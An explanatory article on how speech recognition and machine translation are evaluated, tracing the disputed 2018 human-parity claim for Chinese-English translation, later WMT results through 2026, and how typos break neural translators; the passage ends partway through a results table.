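Suppose a patient tells a nurse, "I take one white pill at night and then I sleep fine." One recogniser adds "you know" at the beginning and end. Another transcribes the sentence correctly but then adds "and two at noon" during the pause that follows. Each has inserted four words into a twelve-word sentence, so each has a WER of 4/12, or 33.3%. The first transcript is harmless, but the second records three pills a day instead of one.

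Tawara and colleagues propose a measure that takes meaning into account. Their program converts the reference and the transcript into vectors that represent their meaning, and gives a larger penalty when the vectors are less similar. When a recogniser added "yeah yeah yeah" to a six-word sentence, WER was 50% but the new measure was 5%. When "it is lovely" became "it is not", WER was 33% but the new measure was 67%. The choice of measure can also change which system scores better. On two-person interviews, a recogniser called VibeVoice made more word errors than a system from NTT but had a slightly lower error rate by meaning.

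A high WER can also make a transcript seem less useful than it is. Cornell and colleagues had a language model write summaries of about 200 words from the office-meeting transcripts submitted to the eighth CHiME challenge. Summaries of transcripts with error rates above 50% were roughly as good as summaries of the best transcripts, which had error rates of around 11%, though language models did much of the grading. A short summary needs only the main points of a meeting, so errors would matter much more in a record of who agreed to do what.

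## Why did machine translation match humans under one evaluation and not under another?

People's judgments of translations can depend on what researchers show them. Microsoft released the translations and raters' scores from its 2018 Chinese-English result, and three other teams then evaluated the same translations in different ways. All three found that raters preferred the human translation.

### What Microsoft measured

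Hassan and colleagues started from the intuitive definition that a machine has reached parity if a bilingual person judges its translation to be as good as a human one. For a whole test set, they replaced this with the statistical definition given earlier, by which parity means no significant difference between the ratings of the machine and human translations.

Microsoft's evaluation used 2,001 Chinese sentences from news articles that WMT, the yearly translation competition, had used in 2017. WMT's own English translation was known to contain errors, so Microsoft ordered a new one and told the translators not to use online translation engines.

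The raters were bilingual crowd workers, 15 in each round. They used a method called direct assessment, moving a slider to rate how accurately the English conveyed the meaning of a Chinese sentence. They saw no reference translation, since one might have biased them towards similar wording. The team also mixed in deliberately damaged translations and excluded workers who failed to notice the damage. As Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) point out in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, the sentences came in random order, so workers judged each one without seeing the rest of its article.

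| Translation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's best system | 69.0 |
| New human translation | 68.5 |
| Google Translate output with human corrections | 67.3 |
| WMT's original human translation | 62.1 |
| Google Translate | 54.1 |

The half-point difference between the system and the new human translation was not significant, so the result met the definition of human parity. Microsoft made the test harder for its own system by ordering a better human translation than WMT's. With WMT's translation as the baseline, it could have claimed a lead of almost seven points.

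These scores come from one sample of sentences, which the workers rated three times. On each of three further samples, the human translation scored 0.7 to 2.1 points higher than the system, but none of these differences was significant. Hassan and colleagues did not pool the samples because pooling could have interfered with the standardisation of the raters' scores.

"Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation" did not claim that its system was better than the human translators, and it noted that machine translation remains much weaker where training data are scarce. It also reported a check of 500 of the system's sentences, which found incorrect words in 7.6%, bad grammar in 6.3%, missing words in 5.5% and wrong names in 4.4%.

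### Single sentences and whole articles

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, suspected that raters had missed errors because they saw each sentence alone. They hired professional translators to compare the system's translation with Microsoft's new human translation, sometimes one sentence at a time and sometimes as a whole news article. The translators chose the better version or declared a tie. Four judged adequacy with the Chinese text in view, and four others judged fluency from the English alone.

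| Judgements | System better | Tie | Human better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, single sentences | 103 | 19 | 86 |
| Adequacy, whole articles | 74 | 22 | 104 |
| Fluency, single sentences | 66 | 36 | 106 |
| Fluency, whole articles | 44 | 57 | 99 |

The team analysed these counts with a sign test, which ignores ties and treats the remaining judgements like coin tosses. If raters had no preference, about half of the 189 untied judgements on single sentences would favour the human translation. The actual number was 86, well within the range of chance (p = 0.24). For whole articles, 104 of 178 untied judgements favoured the human translation, which chance would rarely produce (p < 0.05).

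A significant result and a non-significant one can be close together, so it helps to compare the sentence and article results directly. The human translation won 46% of the untied judgements on sentences and 58% on articles. If all the judgements are independent, a difference this large has a p-value of about 0.01. More than one translator judged each article, so the judgements are not fully independent and the evidence is somewhat weaker than that. One of the four adequacy raters also preferred the system's articles, by 26 to 24.

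Showing raters whole articles might make a difference because Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, with no record of how it had translated a name earlier in the text. In a six-sentence article about a new app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The system translated the name as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who sees only the sentence with "WeChat mobile" has little reason to object, but someone reading the whole article would think it was about three products.

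The two teams that re-examined Microsoft's result in 2018 later worked together on *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020), which gives more examples of this kind. The system translated the name of a Hong Kong festival as "2016 Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and "2016 Python Cultural Festival" in the next. It also wrote "his family" when referring to a female Olympic shooter's family.

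Context explains only part of the difference. Raters judging fluency preferred the human translation even on single sentences, by 106 to 66. On Microsoft's slider, workers rated only accuracy, so they had no separate way to mark a sentence down for awkward English. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk had expected fluency to be the system's strength. One explanation they offer is that machine translations tend to be more literal, which appeals to raters whose first language is Chinese when they can see the Chinese text.

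English-Czech results also suggest that context matters. At WMT in 2018, raters scored a system above the human translation, although the organisers warned against treating this as proof of parity. When WMT tested the same system again in 2019, the human translation was significantly better. Läubli and colleagues report that the human lead, in standardised scores, was 0.11 to 0.22 when raters saw isolated sentences, 0.24 when they scored sentences in the order of the article, and 0.39 when they scored whole documents.

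### Chinese that had started out as English

About half of the 2,001 Chinese sentences had been translated from English. To save money, WMT used the same texts to test both directions, so it took about 1,000 sentences from Chinese news and 1,000 from English news and had people translate each set into the other language. Microsoft's system was therefore translating about half of the test sentences back into English.

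Translated text, known as translationese, tends to be simpler and more regular than original writing. Toral and colleagues checked this for the WMT sentences by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words in samples of equal length. The ratio was 13% higher for the original Chinese, so its vocabulary was more varied.

They then asked five bilingual raters to rank the human, Microsoft and Google translations of 49 articles, with the neighbouring sentences in view. They converted the rankings into scores using TrueSkill, a method for rating players from their game results. On text originally in Chinese, the human translation scored 1.94 and Microsoft's system 1.20, a significant difference. On text originally in English, Microsoft's system scored 1.06 and the human translation 0.77, but the difference was not significant.

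Microsoft's own ratings contain the same pattern. Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019), in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, split them by original language:

| Average score | Originally Chinese | Originally English | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| New human translation | 67.1 | 70.0 | 68.5 |
| Microsoft's best system | 64.3 | 73.8 | 69.0 |

The tie came from averaging the machine's 2.8-point deficit on text originally written in Chinese with its 3.8-point lead on text originally written in English. The deficit matters more to users, because few people need to translate Chinese text that already exists in English. When Toral and colleagues analysed Microsoft's ratings for the originally Chinese sentences alone, the human lead was significant.

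The human translations of the other half may also have been poor. One English headline read "An open, industrial loft in DTLA gets a cozy makeover" (DTLA is downtown Los Angeles). A translator put it into faulty Chinese that implied the loft was carrying out the makeover. Microsoft's human translator then turned the Chinese back into English as "A comfortable makeover was provided to the open factory building design of DTLA". Microsoft's system produced "DTLA's open-plan factory loft has undergone a comfortable makeover", which both professional translators in the study thought was better. Toral and colleagues suspect that the human translations were produced by inexperienced translators, or by someone lightly correcting machine output. Correcting machine output would have broken Microsoft's instructions, and the only evidence for it is the quality of the English.

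The effect of translationese extends beyond Chinese. Graham and colleagues compared the scores of systems that entered WMT in 2017 and 2018, and nearly all did better on text originally written in the target language. The average gain ranged from 1.7 points for Russian-English to 18 for English-Latvian. Because competing systems mostly gained together, human raters' rankings of them usually changed little. Translationese can distort a comparison between systems and people more. In Microsoft's ratings, the system scored 9.5 points higher on translationese, while the human translation scored only 2.9 points higher.

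### Who does the rating

Toral and colleagues also compared rankings by two professional translators with rankings by three bilingual researchers in language technology who had no training in translation. On originally Chinese text, the professionals' rankings gave the human translation a TrueSkill score of 2.25 and Microsoft's system 1.20. The researchers' rankings gave scores of 1.32 and 0.94. The difference between the human and machine translations was statistically significant only in the professionals' rankings.

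The professionals also agreed with each other more. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

Here P(A) is the proportion of judgements on which raters agree and P(E) is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk's raters agreed on 49% of their judgements of the adequacy of articles. They would have agreed on about 41% by chance, so kappa was 0.13.

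In Toral and colleagues' study, agreement between raters (kappa) was 0.254 for the two professionals and 0.130 for the three researchers on the 18 articles that everyone rated. The gap was smaller over all 49 articles, at 0.265 against 0.196, but one of the researchers did not finish that set. With so few raters, it is also hard to separate the effect of expertise from that of native language, since all three researchers were native speakers of Chinese and one of the professionals was a native speaker of English.

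Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) provide better evidence in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. They had crowd workers and professional translators rate translations from WMT's 2020 round on the same scale of 0 to 6, and both groups could scroll through the whole document.

| Average rating | Human translations | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-English, crowd workers | 5.09, 5.03 | 5.11 |
| Chinese-English, professionals | 4.34, 4.29 | 4.03 |
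| English-German, crowd workers | 5.31, 5.20, 5.04 | 5.11 |
| English-German, professionals | 5.16, 4.90, 4.32 | 3.95 |

The crowd workers barely distinguished the best Chinese-English system from the human translations, while the professionals rated both human translations clearly higher. For German, the crowd workers ranked two human translations first but placed the third, whose writers had paraphrased an existing translation as much as possible, below two systems. The professionals ranked this third translation above every system, which suggests that the crowd workers had penalised it for not being literal. The professionals' averages are also less noisy, because they gave three ratings per segment (usually a sentence) and the crowd workers gave only one, but noise alone would not consistently favour the machines.

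### How many sentences the raters saw

Microsoft reported at least 1,827 ratings for each system, but Graham and colleagues found that these covered only 181 different sentences, 92 of them originally Chinese. Rating one sentence repeatedly gives a good estimate of how well the system translated that sentence, but little information about how well it translates others.

A test's statistical power, the probability that it will detect a real difference, depends on the number of sentences. Researchers commonly aim for at least 80%. Graham and colleagues measured the size of a difference as the probability that a human translation scores lower than the system's, so 0.5 means the two are level. For the originally Chinese sentences, the value was about 0.45. A test with 92 sentences would detect a difference of this size less than a third of the time, so failing to find one is weak evidence of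 parity.

They therefore repeated the evaluation with about 900 different sentences, all originally Chinese. As in Microsoft's study, the participants were crowd workers using a 0–100 scale, but this time the 131 participants saw the sentences in the order of the article. The human translation averaged 80.3 and Microsoft's system 76.5, a significant difference. So professional translators make it easier to see a difference, but crowd workers were enough to find this one.

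The same workers also scored whole documents. The human translation again scored higher, 78.9 to 76.0, but with only a little over 100 documents for each type of translation, the difference was not significant. A team with only these scores could have announced parity a second time. Giving raters more context usually means collecting fewer judgements, which makes a false tie more likely. Rating every sentence within its article, as in the main part of this experiment, avoids most of this problem.

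Graham and colleagues criticise the two 2018 re-evaluations for using few raters, who often disagreed. They also criticise Läubli, Sennrich and Volk for including only 55 documents. These are good reasons not to trust the exact size of the human lead. But low statistical power mainly causes researchers to miss differences, so it can't easily explain why both teams found a human lead.

### The "super-human" results of 2019

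By 2019, WMT had dropped translationese from its test sets, and raters scored sentences in their original order. Some systems still did as well as people or better. In the official results, a Facebook system was significantly better than the human translation from English into German and matched it from English into Russian. Several systems matched the human translation from German into English.

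Toral (2020) repeated the comparison in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*. WMT's raters were still crowd workers and machine translation researchers, and they saw only one sentence at a time, so they had to remember earlier sentences and could not look ahead. Toral recruited eight translators and six other bilingual people. They compared human and machine translations side by side, with the neighbouring source sentences on screen and the full source text in a separate file. The test used only about 300 sentences for each language pair.

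From English into German, the translators preferred the human version 36.9% of the time and Facebook's 34.9%. The other raters preferred Facebook's 42.3% of the time and the human version 36.7%. Neither difference was significant, which supports parity but not the "super-human" result. For Russian, both groups significantly preferred the human translation, so a lack of expertise does not explain why WMT's raters had found parity there. The extra context or the side-by-side comparison may explain the different result.

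The German-English result depended on which human translation the system had to match. WMT's raters used one of two human translations as a reference and scored the other, along with Facebook's output, against it. This can favour a translation that happens to be worded like the reference. Facebook's output was much closer to the reference than the other human translation was, scoring 35.9 against 21.9 on BLEU, which measures overlap in wording.

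Toral instead had two translators compare Facebook's output, WMT's reference translation and a second professional translation with the German text. They significantly preferred the second professional translation to Facebook's, choosing it in 325 of 544 untied judgements. But they had no significant preference between Facebook's output and WMT's reference, which they chose in 255 of 529.

Microsoft's result also depends on who produced the human translation. Läubli and colleagues ordered a second translation of the originally Chinese articles from another agency, which had a native speaker revise the English. When professional translators judged whole articles for adequacy, they preferred this version 50% of the time and Microsoft's system 41%, a difference that was not significant. For fluency, they preferred the human version by 61% to 18%. The revision had apparently made the English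 smoother but lost some content. A bilingual member of the team checked 150 sentences and found content missing from 62 in this translation, 34 in the system's and 22 in Microsoft's own human translation.

Toral raises but does not settle the question of whether a machine should have to match an average professional translator or an excellent one, as Deep Blue had to beat the world chess champion. Toral also asks whose judgement should count, since most people who use machine translation are not translators. Readers who prefer the machine's style have a good reason to use it, but their satisfaction is not evidence that the translation is as good as a human's if they fail to notice that it has changed the meaning.

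### Marking errors instead of giving scores

A single score does not show what a rater objected to, so Freitag and colleagues asked professional translators to mark every error in the 2020 translations, up to five per segment, using a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Raters highlight the faulty words and record the type and severity of the error. Each error adds points to the segment's score, so lower scores are better. A major error, which could mislead or confuse a reader, adds 5 points. A minor one adds 1, or 0.1 if it concerns only punctuation, and a hopelessly garbled segment gets 25. A segment with one wrong word that changes the meaning and one awkward phrase gets 6.

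From Chinese into English, the two human translations averaged 3.4 and 3.6 error points per segment, while the best of the eight systems averaged 5.0. WMT's crowd workers had scored only one of the human translations, and they ranked it below all eight systems. From English into German, the three human translations averaged 0.8, 0.9 and 1.4 error points, and the best system averaged 2.0.

In translations from Chinese, the best system made nearly the same number of minor errors as people did, and almost the whole gap between them came from major errors. Systems lost 1.9 times as many points as people for mistranslated words and phrases when translating from Chinese, and 4.3 times as many when translating into German. But people added information that was not in the source more often than the systems did, and in the Chinese-English texts they also left out more. Freitag and colleagues think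 translators may sometimes give up a little accuracy to make a text read well.

Raters still disagree when they mark errors. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models*, a 2023 paper on getting language models to mark errors in the same way, reports agreement between pairs of raters in this study of about 0.58 for English-German and 0.41 for Chinese-English. Agreement was lower under direct assessment.

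Error counts from different studies are hard to compare. Hassan and colleagues found incorrect words in 7.6% of the sentences they checked. Läubli and colleagues checked 150 sentences from the same system and found incorrect words in 57%. Harder sentences may explain part of this difference, but the annotator in the Läubli study was probably much stricter. That annotator applied the same standard to all the translations, without knowing which were human, and found at least one error in 118 of the system's sentences, compared with 81 of the sentences in Microsoft's human translation.

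### Systems that translate whole documents

Microsoft's 2018 system had no access to the name it had used for the app two sentences earlier. The large language models in WMT's rounds of 2024 to 2026 can process a whole article before translating it, so there is less reason to expect inconsistent names and pronouns. Läubli and colleagues had suggested that systems with access to the whole document might narrow the gap. Such systems can still be inconsistent, and only testing them can show how often.

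Raters now also need the whole article because judging single sentences could underrate a good document-level system or overrate a bad one. Raters who see one sentence at a time cannot credit a system for using the same name for the app throughout. A system that translates a whole article might also leave out a sentence or move a detail to a different one, and raters can notice this only if they have the full source text.

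The other criticisms concern the texts, the raters, the size of the sample and the human translation used for comparison. They apply to any system, whether it processes one sentence at a time or a whole book. A language model would probably also translate Chinese more accurately when the text had itself been translated from English, and crowd workers would still miss some of the model's subtler errors.

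The older systems would not have matched people even with access to the whole document. Läubli and colleagues checked 150 sentences and found errors classed as apparent only from context in 12 of the system's translations and 6 of Microsoft's human translations. That count excludes some inconsistent names, which were put in another category, but wrong words were much more common, appearing in 85 of the system's sentences and 51 of the human ones. Newer systems may well choose words better for reasons unrelated to context. Freitag and colleagues concluded that machine translation was "still far from human parity", but they studied systems from 2020, so their error counts can't be used to measure the gap for 2026 models.

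## Does the comparison with human translators depend on how hard the texts are?

Raters in WMT's yearly competition usually still put the human translation first in 2022 and 2023, but not in 2024. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) compiles the rounds in which raters marked every error (the MQM method) in both the human and machine translations. Where a table row gives two ranks, raters assessed two human translations.

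| Year | Languages | Rank of human translation | Segments with an error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English-German | 1 and 3 of 16 | 30.3 |
| 2022 | English-Russian | 1 of 16 | 40.5 |
| 2022 | English-Chinese | 1 of 13 | 86.2 |
| 2023 | English-German | 1 of 13 | 58.9 |
| 2023 | Hebrew-English | 1 of 13 | 30.2 |
| 2023 | Chinese-English | 12 of 16 | 86.7 |
| 2024 | English-German | 6 and 9 of 19 | 41.9 |
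| 2024 | English-Spanish | 8 of 15 | 18.6 |
| 2024 | Japanese-Chinese | 2 of 15 | 31.8 |

The percentage of flawed segments, shown in the last column, does not predict a translation's rank. The Spanish translation had the fewest flawed segments but came eighth, while the English-Chinese one had errors in 86% of its segments and came first. Raters and texts changed from year to year, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Still, the Spanish translation's eighth place mostly reflects how good the competing systems had become.

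The Chinese-English result of 2023, in which the human translation finished behind eleven systems, probably has a different explanation. The human translation was probably just poor. Machines had not overtaken people in general, since human translations from Hebrew and into German beat every system that year.

Many of the errors were plain mistakes rather than matters of taste. Raters found added content in every set of human translations and untranslated source text in seven of the nine. Wrong names made up between 2.6% and 14.7% of the errors in the three sets where raters recorded them separately.

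Such errors also distort the scores given by programs that rely on a reference translation. Kim and colleagues swapped the names in good reference translations, so that a painting by Vicente Siso became one by Pablo Picasso. None of the programs reliably caught the change. Among nine translation systems, it reversed the order of up to 8 of the 36 possible pairs.

First place is a strict standard, since a translation in second place may be statistically tied with the winner. WMT therefore also sorts entries into clusters that its significance tests can separate. Human translators did better by this measure in 2024. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) put the human translation in the winning cluster for 7 of 11 language pairs.

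### Choosing harder texts

By 2024, WMT's test was so easy that it could no longer separate the best systems. Its raters mostly used Error Span Annotation (ESA), marking each error as minor or major and then scoring the passage from 0 to 100. According to *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025), the best system for each language that year almost always scored between 90 and 100. From English into Spanish, the top systems made hardly any errors. When two translations are nearly flawless, raters can compare little besides style.

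The same paper tested ways to predict how hard a text is before anyone translates it. For its 2025 round, WMT used the best one, a language model trained to predict translation scores from the source text alone. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that they ran the model on every paragraph, averaged the results for each document and kept the documents with the worst predicted scores, after removing garbled ones by hand. For speech, they started with about 2,700 YouTube videos per language and ended up with between 59 and 86 short clips.

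They did this for news, social media and speech, but had too little fiction or dialogue to choose from. They then gave raters the half of the whole test set on which the systems' translations differed most. So the scores are for texts chosen to be difficult.

The table shows the average scores for the 13 language pairs that had a human translation and ESA ratings.

| Languages | Human | Best system |
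|---|---|---|
| English-Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English-Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English-Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English-Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 (GPT-4.1) |
| English-Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English-Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Czech-Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English-Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
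| English-Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English-Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English-Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 (Algharb) |
| Czech-German | 82.8 | 90.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English-Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

Every difference in the table is statistically significant. Raters used MQM for two further language pairs. The human translation won from Japanese into Chinese and tied with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Shy-hunyuan-MT from English into Korean. Across all 15 pairs, at least one system beat the human translation in nine, the human translation won in five, and one was a tie.

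Human translations reached the winning cluster in 7 of 11 cases in 2024 and in 6 of 15 in 2025, when the texts were chosen to be harder. This doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty, because the systems had also improved and the languages were partly different. But there is also reason to expect difficulty to have little effect on the comparison, because the difficulty model predicts low scores, and a text on which machines score low may be hard for people too. Kocmi and colleagues say that choosing difficult texts also made good human translations harder to obtain.

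### How good were the human translations of 2025?

WMT got its human translations from professional agencies, and different sponsors paid for different languages, so quality varied. Kocmi and colleagues note that these translations do not necessarily get the careful revision that a sworn translation or a published book gets. The Russian translation, which scored 70.5, also did worst when two language models graded the human translations. However, the same models also rated the Icelandic translation poorly, while human raters put it well ahead of every system.

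The ratings also have weaknesses. One person rated all the Czech-German translations and another rated all the English-Czech ones, so the machine's lead in each pair could partly reflect one person's taste. English-Chinese had 39 raters, but their scores on the same passages correlated at only 0.23.

A researcher with translation experience rechecked the Serbian results on 40 documents and found that some of the official raters had marked correct passages as wrong and missed nonexistent words in the translations. The recheck suggested that the official scores may have underrated the human translation, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still had a higher score and fewer errors. The researcher also marked passages that kept the meaning and sounded completely natural but departed from the English wording. These made up 4.2% of the words in the human translation and about 3.5% in Gemini's. A smaller system,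 GemTrans, had the most, at 5.7%, but it also made many grammatical errors. This is one person's judgement of a small sample, but it supports the view that the best system's lead in Serbian was real, at least over this human translation.

A system can beat a human translator and still translate badly, as happened with Maasai, a language of Kenya with little written text for training. Gemini's translations scored 9.8 out of 100 and the human ones 9.6, which counts as a win for Gemini under WMT's statistical test. Kocmi and colleagues call the translations largely unusable, and several systems often wrote Swahili instead of Maasai. The four raters barely agreed, with a correlation of 0.17, so the low human score may reflect unreliable rating as much as poor translation.

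Machines do not always trail people in languages with little training data, however. For Bhojpuri, spoken in India and Nepal, Gemini scored 94.9 and the human translation 92.6. For Icelandic, the human translation led by almost ten points. The systems' scores differed most for Egyptian Arabic, where GPT-4.1 came within 1.5 points of the human translation, while Shy-hunyuan-MT, which automatic measures had ranked first, scored 3.2. Systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the Egyptian dialect the task required.

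Surprisingly, the best systems usually scored higher on fiction than on any other kind of text. In translation into Chinese, for example, the top system scored 98.3 on fiction and 83.7 on speech. But the English fiction was two chapters of one amateur story, and it had not gone through the selection for difficulty. Raters who look for errors may also give a high score to a translation that has no mistakes but loses the author's voice, so these scores are weak evidence that machines can translate literature as well as people.

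### The 2026 results

The 2026 texts were again harder than the 2024 texts. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from the company Cohere, describes an experiment in which people rated the same system on both sets. In languages with plenty of training data, the 2024 set was much easier and nearly solved. Different people rated the two sets in different months, but the error marking was otherwise similar.

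*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) analysed the ratings that WMT released. Human translations were available for only 6 of the 16 language pairs studied. Some translators worked from scratch, while others did post-editing, which means correcting a machine's output. The translations from scratch had the highest average score of all 44 entries. Post-edited translations came eighth when each rated segment counted equally, and second when each document did. The ranks differ because a spoken clip counted as one segment, while a software document, which was much easier to translate, could have dozens.

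The choice of languages may explain this apparent recovery for human translators. Three of the six pairs were English into Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, and people had won all three in 2025. The averages also cover different material, since most systems translated into many languages for which there was no human entry. Without a ranking for each language, the overall ranking can't show whether people beat the best system on the same texts.

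Kanojia and colleagues made one direct comparison on identical segments, between human translations from scratch and their own competition entry. A program had selected the entry's translations from the output of seven models. On spoken clips, the human translations averaged 83.4 and the machine entry averaged 69.2. On everything else, the averages were 83.8 and 80.2. The human translations therefore scored about the same on both kinds of material, while the machine entry scored much lower on speech.

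The 14-point gap overstates how far behind the best systems were, because the program often picked the output of weaker models. Where it picked GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, the entry scored about 80 on speech. Most of the remaining gap may come from the input. The raters judged the translations against the video, but the models behind this entry worked from an automatic transcript and, at best, a written description of the pictures. If the transcript has a word wrong, a model has to guess what the speaker said, while someone who can play the video can hear it.

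People can also still improve machine translations of everyday commercial text by post-editing them. *LocQE* (2026) includes ratings of English-German localisation, the adaptation of products and their texts for another market. Raters preferred the human-corrected version 61% of the time and the uncorrected machine translation 14% of the time. But these translators started from machine output, so the result doesn't show that they would have done better than the machine on their own.

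Human raters ranked the 2026 translations made from scratch first, but an automatic evaluation ranked the post-edited ones higher. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), a language model searched the translations for errors without seeing a reference. Its average rank for post-edited translations was 1.3, the best of any entry, and for translations from scratch it was 13.3. The paper suggests that the post-edited versions may simply have been more polished, or that such a judge tolerates translations that stay close to the structure of the original and penalises a translator's freer choices. The human ranking favours the second explanation. Anyone who relied on this judge alone would have concluded that about a dozen systems translate better than a person working from scratch.

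### A test made of failures

For the Last Translation Benchmark, Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) asked people around the world to send in texts, images, recordings and videos that leading systems mistranslate. The September 2026 version has 3,456 inputs in 109 languages. For each input, the contributor supplies a correct translation and one or more rules that any acceptable translation must satisfy, and another contributor checks the submission.

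One of the sentences to be translated into Czech is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record". "Nurse" can refer to a man or a woman, but the usual Czech word, *sestra*, also means "sister" and refers to a woman. A translator has to notice that only men can hold a men's record and then choose a different noun. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote *sestry*, the plural of *sestra*. The human translation uses *zdravotníci*, a masculine word for health workers.

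The rule for this sentence forbids *sestra* and similar words because the nurses are men. All three systems fail it and the human translation passes. A language model checks the translations against the rule. Without the rule, it might overlook the men's record just as the translating model did, but with it, the model only has to look at one noun. The rule doesn't cover anything else, such as whether "health workers" is too broad for "nurses".

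Zouhar and colleagues contrast this with a sentence from WMT's 2026 test, in which someone says of what is evidently a racehorse that "he was enthusiastic today and travelling beautifully". Google Translate translated "travelling" with the Czech verb for going on a journey, which is a real mistake. Human raters gave its translation 70, the lowest of four scores, but it scored 86.0 on an automatic measure, the highest of the four. The raters gave GPT-5.6 Sol 100 and the human translator 90. Zouhar and colleagues consider most of the marked errors subjective, and ask what it means for a translation to be 90% correct. Checking a translation against a rule gives a clearer result, because the translation either satisfies the rule or does not.

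The benchmark does not measure how well systems translate in general. Contributors looked for failures, so the pass rate is low by design, and Zouhar and colleagues state that the examples are not meant to represent what a typical user experiences. The human translations are not a fair baseline either, because whoever wrote *zdravotníci* knew what the sentence was testing. A translator with a thousand sentences to finish that day might well write *sestry* too.

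### How a system can match people and still fail

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system scores 92 on ordinary passages and 40 on passages like the one about the nurses. A human translator scores 90 and 88. If h is the share of trap passages in a test, the averages are:

System: 92(1 − h) + 40h = 92 − 52h

H: 90(1 − h) + 88h = 90 − 2h

The system and the translator score equally when h, the share of trap passages, is 0.04. The system wins by 91.0 to 90.0 in a test with 2% trap passages and loses by 86.8 to 89.8 in a test with 10%, although only the selection of texts has changed.

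The example assumes that the traps hardly trouble the human translator. If both scores fell by 50 points on hard passages, the system would stay two points ahead no matter how many of those passages the test contained. This may be roughly what happened in 2025 with some of the news and social media texts, which were also hard for the agencies' translators. The comparison changes when a text is much harder for one side than for the other. The sentence about the nurses is much harder for machines, as is a faulty transcript of a video that the translator can watch. A long technical document full of terms that people have to look up might be much harder for them than for machines.

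Parity on typical text therefore describes performance on a particular mix of passages, which may differ from a user's own. The severity of errors also matters, and WMT warns that an average over a general test set can hide serious flaws. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that one critical mistake may be enough to destroy a user's trust. That would help explain why the public still regards machine translation as unreliable when some researchers describe it as on par with lay translators in major languages.

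## How do small changes to the input break encoder-decoder systems?

A few typos can make a text much harder for a machine while barely slowing a human reader. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) gave an English-Chinese system a passage that began "Republicans Abroad are not running a similar election", which it translated well. They then deleted five letters, so that the passage began "Repulicans Abroad ar not runing a simila election", and the system produced a Chinese translation about administrators' right to delete comments.

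Researchers use the term "brittleness" for a large loss of performance after a minor change to the input. The claims of human parity in translation were based on tests with edited news, which contains few typing errors, so those tests could reveal little about brittleness.

### From a typo to a wrong sentence

A typical neural translator has a fixed vocabulary of word pieces derived from its training text. Common words usually have their own piece, but a misspelled word has to be built from smaller ones. "Similar" might be a single piece, while "simila" might become "sim" and "ila". In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) found that an older translation model needed 1.25 pieces per word for clean English test sentences and 2.71 for sentences with keyboard errors.

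The encoder learned its vectors for "sim" and "ila" from other words that contain them, so these vectors carry little information about similarity. Since every vector also depends on the neighbouring words, the typo changes the vectors of correctly spelled words too.

The decoder then chooses its words using the altered vectors. For a source sentence x, it gives a translation with the words y₁ to yₘ the probability

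P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(yₘ | y₁, …, yₘ₋₁, x)

The decoder bases each word partly on the words before it. During training, those earlier words come from a human translation, but in use they come from the decoder's own output. After a wrong word, the decoder has to continue a sentence unlike those it was trained to continue. *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (Wang and Sennrich, 2020) found that this mismatch, known as exposure bias, is partly to blame for invented translations of unfamiliar kinds of text. These translations can still be fluent, like the sentences Whisper writes during silences.

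Xu and colleagues found that the decoder still used the source when it produced unrelated translations, but only a small part of it. They estimated how much each source piece and each earlier output word contributed to the next word. The source as a whole contributed slightly more to unrelated translations than to normal ones, so the decoder was not simply continuing its own sentence. However, the contribution came from fewer pieces, disproportionately near the start of the source sentence, and it shifted less from one output word to the next.

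### Ordinary typing errors

In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) tested three kinds of translation system on TED talks with added errors. Nematus processed word pieces, char2char processed single letters, and charCNN built a vector for each word from its letters. In separate tests, they swapped two neighbouring letters inside every word of at least four letters, and replaced one letter in every word with one from a neighbouring key. They also collected real mistakes from sources such as Wikipedia edits and language learners' essays, and replaced every word for which they had a misspelling, which changed about 40% of the German words.

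| German-English, BLEU | Clean | Swapped letters | Wrong key | Real mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | 34.8 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
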